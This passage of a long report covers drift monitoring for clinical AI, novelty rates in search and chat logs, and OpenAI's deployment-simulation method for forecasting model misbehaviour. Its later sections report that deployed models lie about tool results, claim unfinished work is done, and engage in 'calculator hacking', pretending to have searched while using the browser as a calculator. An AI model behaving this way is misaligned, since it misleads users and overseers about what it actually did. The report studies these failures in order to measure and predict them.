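The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are too extreme. At a slope of 1, differences in predicted risk match the real ones. At a slope of 0.71, if the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the true ratio is only about five. Such a model may still rank patients fairly well but put the wrong number of them over an alert threshold. In the first six months, the deterioration tool's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its slope had already dropped to 0.88.

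Changes in patient demographics were only weakly and inconsistently associated with the loss of calibration, so monitoring them would have given little warning. Missing inputs and changes in which data were available were clearly associated with it in all four tools. For the two tools used in acute care, the missing inputs were often recent vital signs, pending lab results and unfinished notes. These are associations across four tools in one organization, so they don't establish that missing data caused the decline. But they suggest that hospitals should count missing and late inputs, which they can do as soon as a model runs.

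Monitors can also raise alarms when nothing harmful has happened. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on two chest X-ray classifiers, using 30 distortions such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. A monitor of the classifiers' internal image features raised an alarm in 97% of tests, compared with 52% for a monitor of their outputs. The researchers then altered the internal features in six ways that mathematically could not affect the outputs. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases, and the output monitor in none.

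Measures based on outputs best predicted how much the classifiers' probability estimates would worsen, but a measure based on internal features best predicted losses in AUROC. Badea and colleagues used artificial distortions, and both classifiers fell short of the study's own accuracy standard before the distortions began. The 97% and 52% are therefore not estimates of how often alarms occur in a hospital.

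At one Toronto hospital, Subasri and colleagues detected shifts after doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, and the mortality prediction model got worse for several groups of patients. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for respiratory diseases. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, the monitor detected no shift. The monitor checks only the model's outputs, and the new test may have had little effect on them.

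*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitoring of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes for doctors to correct, at the University of California, San Francisco. Monitors that learned what to look for as data came in detected a shift substantially faster than fixed ones. The cause was a software update that made the drafts more concise. Doctors then had to restructure them or cut unnecessary text less often, so the shift appears to have been an improvement.

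These cases are too few to show what share of alarms come from harmless changes or what share of harmful changes go undetected. To estimate either figure, hospitals would need to record many changes, including ones that set off no alarm, and check the outcomes of each.

Acting on alarms may still help. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. But they also report that it raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, close to guessing. Yet they report scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses on data from 2019 and 2020.

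### What regulators ask for

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, has so far mostly asked how to improve this monitoring. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked what hospitals and developers measure after release, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. The FDA acknowledged in the request that tests on past data are not designed to predict behavior in changing conditions. The document sets no requirements, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

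In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions, some about monitoring after release, and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has separately urged the FDA to update its adverse event reports to capture AI-specific problems, such as unstable algorithms.

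Developers can ask the FDA to authorize some future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA agrees, they can make those changes without a new application each time. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on these plans among the agency's priorities for 2026. A plan could let a developer retrain a model soon after a drift alarm, but only within the plan's limits. It might not cover a new disease that requires a new label.

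The most concrete step so far is a contract that ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced on December 3. On the FDA's behalf, ECRI will monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. The agency has authorized more than 1,600 such devices. According to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, ECRI will test selected devices in its laboratory, and a public website will show the results. ECRI's chief executive has also urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)).

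Pooling data would shorten the wait for confirmed outcomes. Twenty hospitals of the assumed size would together see 86 sepsis cases in about five days, though confirming them would take additional time. But a pooled average could hide a failure at a single hospital, such as one with a new scanner, so ECRI would also need to publish results by site. To estimate a novelty rate, it would have to compare individual patients and scans with those in each device's original tests.

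## Chatbots and agents: what usage logs show

Chatbots receive requests as text, so a company can easily check whether anyone has sent the same message before. The share of messages that count as new depends on how closely a message must match an earlier one to count as a repeat. In studies of one public chat log, this share ranges from 94% when the match must be exact to 60% when similar meaning is enough. No message counts as new if researchers only sort requests into a few broad types.

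### Exact wording

The best-known figure for how often exact wording is new comes from web search. In a speech in Hamburg, Google's Debbie Weinstein said that 15% of each day's searches had never been made before. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day, so about 2 billion searches a day are new.

In 2007 Google's Udi Manber said that 20–25% of Google searches had never been seen before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007). By 2019, when Google introduced the language model BERT to its search engine, the figure was 15%. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller has since told a New York conference that it is around 15% whenever the company recalculates it, although he had expected AI systems to raise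 it.

If searches always came from the same distribution, a steady novelty rate would mean that the distribution had an extremely heavy tail. When the number of distinct searches in a log of n searches grows as n^α, the novelty rate falls as n^(α−1). With α at one third, as in the 10,000-case log, doubling the log would cut a 15% novelty rate to 9.4%. If doubling the log instead cut the rate only from 15.5% to 14.5%, a change that rounding would hide, α would be about 0.9. An α that high is possible when searches are compared by exact wording, because people can phrase even a short question in very many ways.

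Mueller guesses that the world keeps changing, so people keep looking for new things. A new film or politician prompts searches that nobody would have made before, which could keep the rate high even if the tail were light. Google could test this by picking searches at random from a whole year and counting how many appear nowhere else in its log. If the share is still near 15%, the tail explains the steady rate. If it is much lower, new events are the more likely explanation, because most searches about an event are repeated later the same week.

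A search may count as new only because it contains a typo or this year's date, even if many people have looked for the same thing before. A repeated search may also need a new answer, as with "who won last night", where the correct answer changes from day to day.

Chat messages repeat word for word far less often than searches. *WildChat* is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that 5.81% of 13,197 *WildChat* prompts were exact duplicates, so about 94% were new when they arrived. Chat prompts are often longer than searches, which makes exact repeats less likely. The study also had far fewer prompts to compare than Google, which checks each search against trillions of others.

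### Near-duplicates and scripts

The same study also used a looser rule, which breaks each prompt into overlapping three-word sequences. Two prompts match if at least 90% of the sequences found in either one appear in both. Under this rule, 31.32% of the prompts were duplicates and about 69% were new.

The rule mostly finds long prompts that differ in small details, which is typical of a template that a program fills in, so the extra matches are probably not paraphrases. Changing one word in the middle of a ten-word question alters three of its eight sequences and cuts the overlap to 5/11, or 45%. Changing three separate words in a 200-word prompt can still leave an overlap of 91%.

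*WildChat* contains many of these templates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one that occurs in 81,196 conversations. In the part of *WildChat* used for *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), 30.9% of texts had at least 100 identical copies, and these came from automated pipelines, not from people chatting. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences that reduced the English conversations in a later, larger release by 76%, from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

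Including scripted messages can change the novelty rate several times over. Suppose scripts send 76% of messages, none of them new, and half of the messages from people are new. (Only the 76% comes from the data.) The novelty rate is then 12% for all messages and 50% for messages from people. A team that wants to know what its users will ask needs the second figure. But a script can also put new content into a template, such as a different sentence to translate each time. Counting every use of the template as a repeat would miss these new sentences, and the model may fail on one of them.

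### Semantic caches

Reusing an old answer is cheaper than generating a new one, so companies have a reason to detect paraphrased requests. A semantic cache stores past requests with their answers. It turns each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the stored request with the most similar embedding. If the similarity is above a threshold, the user gets the old answer, which engineers call a hit. The share of requests without a hit is a novelty rate.

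Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025), in *TweakLLM*, cached half of each of two chat logs and searched the cache for matches to the other half. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, where 1 means identical, 60% of *WildChat* requests had no match. The share was 32% for *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare models. People who test several models may well reuse favorite questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of repeated prompts, both within and across months, on Chatbot Arena, the comparison site that supplied part of the *LMSYS* log.

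The threshold has a large effect. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, ran two streams of requests through a cache that started empty: 60,000 chat-style prompts and 150,000 queries from real search logs. A wrong match is a hit whose old answer doesn't fit the new request.

| Threshold | Chat-style: counted as new | Chat-style: wrong matches | Search: counted as new | Search: wrong matches |
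|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.3% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 27.2% | 5.2% | 71.9% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 63.9% | 2.7% | 89.1% | 1.4% |

(All figures are shares of all requests.)

The chat-style stream shows how far off these rates can be, because its true novelty rate has a known upper limit. A language model wrote the 60,000 prompts as paraphrases in 3,500 groups, so at most 3,500 of them, or 5.8%, could be the first of their group. The cache's figure ranges from 0.3% to 63.9%, depending on the threshold. A threshold somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95 would give the right rate, but only because wrong matches and missed matches would cancel out. These artificial prompts can't show how often real chat requests repeat.

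In the search stream, at a threshold of 0.80, the cache found a match for 85.6% of queries, but the match was wrong for 34.3% of all queries. At least 51.3% of queries were therefore true repeats, and at most 48.7% were new. A cautious operator would treat far more of them as new. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) capped wrong answers at 1% of requests on a similar stream, and their best method could then reuse answers for only 6.9% of queries. A low hit rate may therefore reflect an operator's caution, even if users often repeat themselves.

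In an example from Xin and Abouelseoud, the software rates "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" as very similar, although they need different answers. Two differently worded questions about dogs and honey can have the same answer. Embeddings therefore only roughly sort requests by the response they need. Cheema and colleagues tested a cache on pairs of Quora questions that people had labeled as duplicates or not, and found that 97% of its matches were correct at a threshold of 0.97. But the cache missed about four in five of the true duplicates at that threshold, and a novelty count would include all of those as new.

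The same similarity threshold can also give very different match rates in different systems. At 0.80, Cheema and colleagues found matches for 40% and 68% of requests, while Xin and Abouelseoud, using different embedding models and data, found them for 99.7% and 85.6%. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) reports that the share of Quora and Reddit questions without a match fell from 76% at a threshold of 0.98 to 15% at 0.60. Papers on caching often quote a single figure. Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, cite 31% as the share of ChatGPT users' queries that resemble earlier ones, and *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) gives about 33% for both web searches and chat logs. Readers can't compare such figures without knowing the threshold, the embedding model and the size of the log.

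The repeats are also unevenly distributed. Biton and Friedman (2026), in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, grouped the first 100,000 *WildChat* requests by similarity, with a loose threshold equivalent to 0.5. This produced about 73,500 groups, with an average of 1.36 requests each. A few groups were very large and most of the others contained a single request, which suggests a heavy tail. Biton and Friedman note that *WildChat* users often resubmit a request with minor changes in the same session. One person who submits five versions of a question adds four repeats to the log, even if nobody else ever asks it. To find out how often a new user brings something new, a team should count users, for the same reason that Eriksson prefers to count days of butterfly trapping.

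Novelty is harder to measure after the first message of a conversation. A user booking movie tickets may write "Yes, that's right", which is a common message, but the correct reply depends on the preceding conversation. Atalar and colleagues matched follow-up messages in five sets of conversations to the most similar earlier ones, comparing both the message and its history. A language model then judged whether the reply to the earlier message would also suit the new one. Embedding similarity predicted these judgments poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74.

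They then trained a program on such judgments to predict which replies could be reused. With 80% of reuses acceptable under either method, the share of ticket-booking follow-ups that could reuse an old reply rose from 17.3% to 38.9%, so the apparent novelty rate fell from 83% to 61% on the same conversations. Cheema and colleagues used only the first message of each *LMSYS-Chat-1M* conversation, so their 32% doesn't cover follow-ups.

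### Topics and tasks

Most studies of chatbot use sort messages much more coarsely. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Software sorted the messages into 24 topics, which the researchers combined into seven groups. Averaged over the five services, 39.6% of requests were for information, 12.4% were for technical help and 19.0% were classed as "Other/Unknown".

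The novelty rate here is zero because one of the seven groups is a catch-all. The 19.0% would be closer to a real novelty rate if it covered only requests that fit none of the named topics, but it also includes messages the software could not classify. The software's labels matched the researchers' on only 82 of 100 test messages. The mix of requests also varies between services. Seeking information made up 63.3% of requests to Perplexity, a search tool, and 34.2% of those to ChatGPT. A team that moves a model from one product to another can therefore expect the mix to change even if every topic is familiar.

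Privacy rules can hide rare requests in studies like these. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reported only figures that combine more than 200 users. This protects people whose unusual requests might identify them, but it also rules out separate figures for a type of request that only 50 people make.

Even a low cut-off removes the evidence needed to estimate novelty. In the log of 10,000 cases, dropping every kind with fewer than four cases would remove 180 of the 360 kinds but only 2.6% of the cases. No singletons would remain, so the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 1.2% to zero. A company could avoid this by also publishing how many kinds occurred once, twice and three times, without describing them. Those counts are enough for Good–Turing and don't reveal what any user wrote.

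### What benchmarks leave out

The most useful reference set for a developer is often the tests that a model has already passed. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for subjects that standard tests miss. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, each labeled with the concept it seems to represent. They measured how strongly each concept was active while the model read a benchmark's questions, then divided by the average for all concepts, so a score of 1 means average coverage.

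An analysis using Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks found 314 concepts, about 1%, with almost no coverage. These included legal concepts and concepts about the AI itself. One of the least covered was keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay, while discussions of English football were among the best covered.

The 1% is a share of concepts, not the share of real requests that the benchmarks miss. A missing concept could matter in one conversation in ten or in none. To measure how often missing concepts come up, the researchers could run the same autoencoder on a random sample of chats and count those in which a missing concept is strongly active. That count would still leave out new combinations of covered concepts and anything the autoencoder has no feature for.

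*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 questions on climate change that people had put to chatbots with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The share of questions about atmospheric science was 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark, so at least 63% of users' questions were about something else. The benchmark had almost nothing on climate policy or the move to cleaner energy.

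The questions also differed in type. Fact lookups made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, about 40 percentage points more than among users' questions, which more often asked for advice or help with writing. This difference remained when Liu and colleagues compared only questions on atmospheric science, so adding other topics to the benchmark would not fix it. Most of the gap is a difference in proportions rather than novelty, since the benchmark contains some questions of many of these types. The researchers write about benchmarks in general, but their comparison uses only two parts of one benchmark.

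### Comparison with training data

Training data is a much larger reference set, and researchers have mostly compared it with what models write, not with what users ask. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as

min (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))), taken over all documents d in the training data,

where φ turns a text into an embedding and cos is the similarity of two embeddings. This has the same form as Boult and colleagues' definition, but without a threshold.

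Their method works in three steps:

1. A fast search finds the 100 training passages most similar to the output.
2. A slower and more precise program compares the output with those passages piece by piece, in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. The researchers divide the resulting similarity by the typical similarity of human writing that was not in the training data.

A score of 1 means that the output is as close to the training data as new human text is. The researchers applied this measure to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a passage written by a person. Both families stayed closer to their training data when they wrote without a passage to continue. For tests such as math problems, the researchers counted only good answers, because nonsense would also count as novel.

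An earlier study, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), started from real *WildChat* and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* prompts. It also measured how much of the text in the replies matched existing text in stretches of at least 50 characters.

A team could put the user's request in place of y, but would need the full training data, which chatbot companies rarely publish. The result would also be hard to interpret. Training data consists largely of articles, books and code, not requests, so a question about rivers in Peru might not closely resemble any document even though an encyclopedia article answers it. A model can also handle a request that is far from every document by combining things it learned separately.

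### How requests change over time

Any log goes out of date as people start using chatbots for other things. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024 and randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day. The daily samples changed considerably over those six months.

| Type of request | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
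| Gathering information | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

The changes in the population were about three times as large as those in individual users, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as those in individual users. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the mix shifted mainly because people who joined later used Copilot differently. They cite a study of *WildChat* that found that people settle into ways of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations.

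None of these types was new in April, so this is distribution shift with a novelty rate of zero when requests are sorted only by these types. With finer categories, new users probably have a higher novelty rate than existing ones. Suppose that 5% of requests from existing users and 20% from new users are of unfamiliar kinds (invented figures). If new users go from 10% to 30% of the traffic, the overall novelty rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5%, even though nobody has changed their habits. A company could watch for this by estimating the novelty rate separately for new and existing users.

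*WildChat* is a poor guide to such trends. Information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of requests in *WildChat* while it rose in Copilot, although the *WildChat* figures cover a longer period. Hicke and Tomlinson found that *WildChat* has too many heavy users. They also found that templates for tasks such as translation caused huge spikes in its later data, so they excluded everything from September 2024 on. The bias also matters for safety testing, because developers replay *WildChat* conversations to forecast how new models will fail.

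A threshold that was right when the team set it also becomes less reliable as requests change. Cui and colleagues tested a cache whose threshold was tuned on the first 10% of a stream to keep wrong answers below 1%. When they ordered the stream so that its classes arrived one after another, wrong answers rose to 11 to 13% of requests. Real traffic rarely changes that abruptly, but Xin and Abouelseoud also found that changes in how often a match was correct caused a specially trained checking program to do harm on several years of real customer-support messages.

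### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Its situation includes the user's request, the files it can see, the output of its tools and its earlier actions. Two programmers can both write "fix the failing test" and give the agent entirely different problems. Even with identical files, an agent with two reasonable options at each step has more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps. Almost every long task is therefore unique when described in enough detail.

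*SemanticALLI* (2026) measured how often an agent system could reuse past work. None of the 500 test prompts exactly matched an earlier one. About 39% had a match at a similarity of 0.90, so the other 61% counted as new. The system also stores the results of intermediate stages, because a task that is new as a whole may consist largely of familiar parts.

For this reason, the step may be a better unit than the task, but the two give very different rates. If 1% of steps are of a new kind and steps are independent, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The true figure is probably lower, since one strange file can make many steps in the same task unfamiliar. The rate per step also depends on how finely steps are sorted into kinds. If they were sorted into the 668 kinds that Pal and Bhattacharya used for their purchasing log, an agent would rarely take a step with little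 precedent.

Agents also help create the situations they meet. Atalar and colleagues assume that reusing an old reply doesn't change how the conversation continues, which is reasonable if the reply is a good substitute. The equivalent assumption is often false for agents. Suppose an old version always asks before deleting a file, and a new version deletes it without asking. The new version then has to work in a folder with a missing file, a situation that never appears in the old version's log. The novelty rate from that log applies to the old version and may be much too low for the new one.

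Counting how often an agent asks a person for help would be an easy substitute, but the count can change even when the tasks remain equally unfamiliar. A developer could halve it by instructing the agent to ask less often. Counting a driverless car's requests for remote assistance has the same weakness.

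## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's failures

A developer can also forecast how a new model will handle real requests without sorting them into kinds. The developer has the new model answer requests from past conversations with the current model, then counts the bad answers. OpenAI researchers published such a method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. The method measures failures on familiar and novel requests together, so it can't separate the novelty rate from the failure rates in the harm formula. But it shows how well past requests predict later failures.

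Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through the replies for types of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
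4. The researchers add any new types to their list and fix a grading prompt for each type. A language model then grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

A random sample of past conversations contains odd requests about as often as users make them, including requests that the author of a hand-written test might not think of. The new model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of traditional tests.

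The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast 20 types of misbehavior for GPT-5.4, from hate speech to lying about the results of a tool, and retrospectively calculated what the method would have predicted for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out conversations with attached files, business accounts, and traffic from other companies' software and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

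### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Across nine types of disallowed content, 13 failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, got 7 right (54%).

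Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 predictions right and the difficult prompts got 7, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across all types of misbehavior, including those the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

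Forecasting the exact rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is partly because some failures are always far more common than others, so even a forecast of no change could correlate strongly.

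Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with exactly that forecast, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will fail as often as GPT-5.2 did. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | Forecast if nothing changes | Simulation's forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
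| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Each forecast's score was its average surprisal over the real replies, where lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 types but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

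Common failures dominate this average. The simulation does worse than assuming unchanged rates on fabricated facts and better on lying about tools, and these differences almost cancel. Calculator hacking accounts for about nine-tenths of the simulation's remaining deficit. The result depends so heavily on these three categories that one test isn't enough to tell which method is better, but OpenAI has not yet shown that simulation is better overall.

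The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 failure types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. However, the types were grouped in hindsight, and the first group contains those where assuming no change was most wrong. A developer doesn't know before release which types those will be.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Later they found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error raised the p-value for the comparison with assuming no change from 0.20 to 0.66. The first forecasts had given 0.64, so none of the three versions shows a clear gain over that baseline.

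### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught it before that release. Calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. It was relatively common, so finding it doesn't show that the search would catch something rarer or subtler.

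For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change in the rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

To find out where such errors come from, the researchers compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A is the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering old GPT-5.2 conversations in the test environment.
- B comes from GPT-5.4 answering conversations from its own deployment, again in the test environment.
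- C is the real rate after release.

The total error then splits into two factors:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A/B shows the effect of changed conversations, because A and B use the same model and environment. B/C shows the effect of an imperfect test environment. These effects can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error for any type would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test software generated replies differently from the software serving ChatGPT users, a problem they have since fixed. Tools such as web search are also hard to reproduce because their results keep changing.

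Later releases have not yet provided a second full test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, says the simulation had changed too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. It reports that simulated GPT-5.5 differed from the real GPT-5.5 by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures measure B/C, so they can't show how well the method works when what people ask changes.

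### What the forecasts imply about changing traffic

The best evidence here on how fast traffic changes comes from the GPT-5.2 conversations, which ran from December 11 to January 31, and the GPT-5.4 conversations, which ran from March 12 to 26. Over roughly ten weeks, changes in what people asked altered the rate of each misbehavior by at most a factor of 2.5. Some of that change may be noise, since a failure that occurs in 1.3 of 100,000 replies turns up only two or three times in 200,000.

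Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical type of misbehavior, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the last weeks before a release. They caution that OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

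Failure rates can stay stable even when the requests are unfamiliar. An insurer's claims next year will all come from new accidents, yet the total may be close to this year's. Similarly, a forecast could be exact even if every request to a chatbot were new, as long as the average failure rate stayed the same.

Even a new use that goes very badly may barely affect the average. If it makes up a share r of messages and the model fails on it k times as often as on everything else, the overall failure rate rises by a factor of

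1 + r(k − 1).

With r at 1%, the model could fail about 150 times as often as usual on the new use before the overall failure rate rose 2.5-fold. If the usual rate is 10 in 100,000, the model would then be failing on about 1.5% of the new requests.

OpenAI could separate the two with data it already has, by searching the GPT-5.2 conversations for a close match to each GPT-5.4 conversation, as a semantic cache does. The share without a match would be the novelty rate at the similarity threshold used. The failure rates in the matched and unmatched groups would then give f₀ and f₁ in the harm formula. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations should contain almost 250 cases of calculator hacking, which may be enough for a rough comparison.

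### Failures that replay can't reach

Old conversations can't contain uses that begin only after the new model's release. If the new model can book flights and the old one couldn't, few people will have tried to book flights with the old one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. World events and new tools can also change what people ask.

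The simulation also replaces only one reply. The earlier replies came from the old model, so the simulation doesn't test how the new model responds to the consequences of its own earlier choices. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. That result may hold for ordinary chat but is less likely to hold for agents, whose actions help create the situations they meet.

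The rarer a failure is, the more conversations must be replayed to find it. In its summary of the research, OpenAI puts the limit of these experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. On a hypothetical service that handles a billion conversations a day, the same failure would occur about 100 times a day.

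The search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new type of misbehavior, but it could also have missed rare ones. The researchers designed it to rule out, with 95% confidence, any new type more common than about 1 in 35,000. This assumes that the search finds every type with at least ten examples in the sample and that there are at most ten new types. At a billion replies a day, a type just below that rate would still occur more than 28,000 times daily.

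Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias, much as ecologists do with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. This would help with rare failures in existing uses, but there are no conversations to oversample for uses that haven't started yet.

### Older public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT logs, so OpenAI tested whether *WildChat* could take their place. It had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 *WildChat* conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts' average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT data. When OpenAI used *WildChat* to predict which of two models would misbehave less, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

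Replaying *WildChat* conversations also revealed a failure much newer than the conversations themselves. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1 resorted to calculator hacking on these old requests about as often as it had in real use. A new model can therefore fail in ways unfamiliar to anyone who knew only earlier models, even if users' requests stay the same.

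The small gap between 2.44 and 1.75 is weak evidence that requests hardly changed in two to three years. Both averages include errors from the test environment, so their ratio doesn't isolate the effect of older conversations. *WildChat* also differs from ChatGPT in more than age, because it had different users and contains many scripted templates, as its usage logs show. And failures such as harassment may depend more on the model and on a few lasting types of request than on current topics.

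Errors were also much larger than average where use has changed most. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six types of misbehavior closely tied to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other types. The average error for all misaligned behavior was only 3.6-fold, so the 37 probably reflects a few extreme misses that count for less in that average because it was calculated differently. A separate statistical test that allows for small samples also found that predictions were significantly worse for the six.

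This is probably because *WildChat* contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting. A larger sample from WildChat would make the forecasts for rare chat failures more precise, but it would not add the missing long tasks that involve files and tools.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because each step depends on files and online services that may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be dangerous, since it might do the very damage that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the responses that the tools would have given. They supplied this simulator with:

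- the record of the original task, so that identical commands can get identical results
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of earlier commands and their responses
- access to online services that lets it read but not change anything

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A third model saw the real and simulated versions of the same final turn and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

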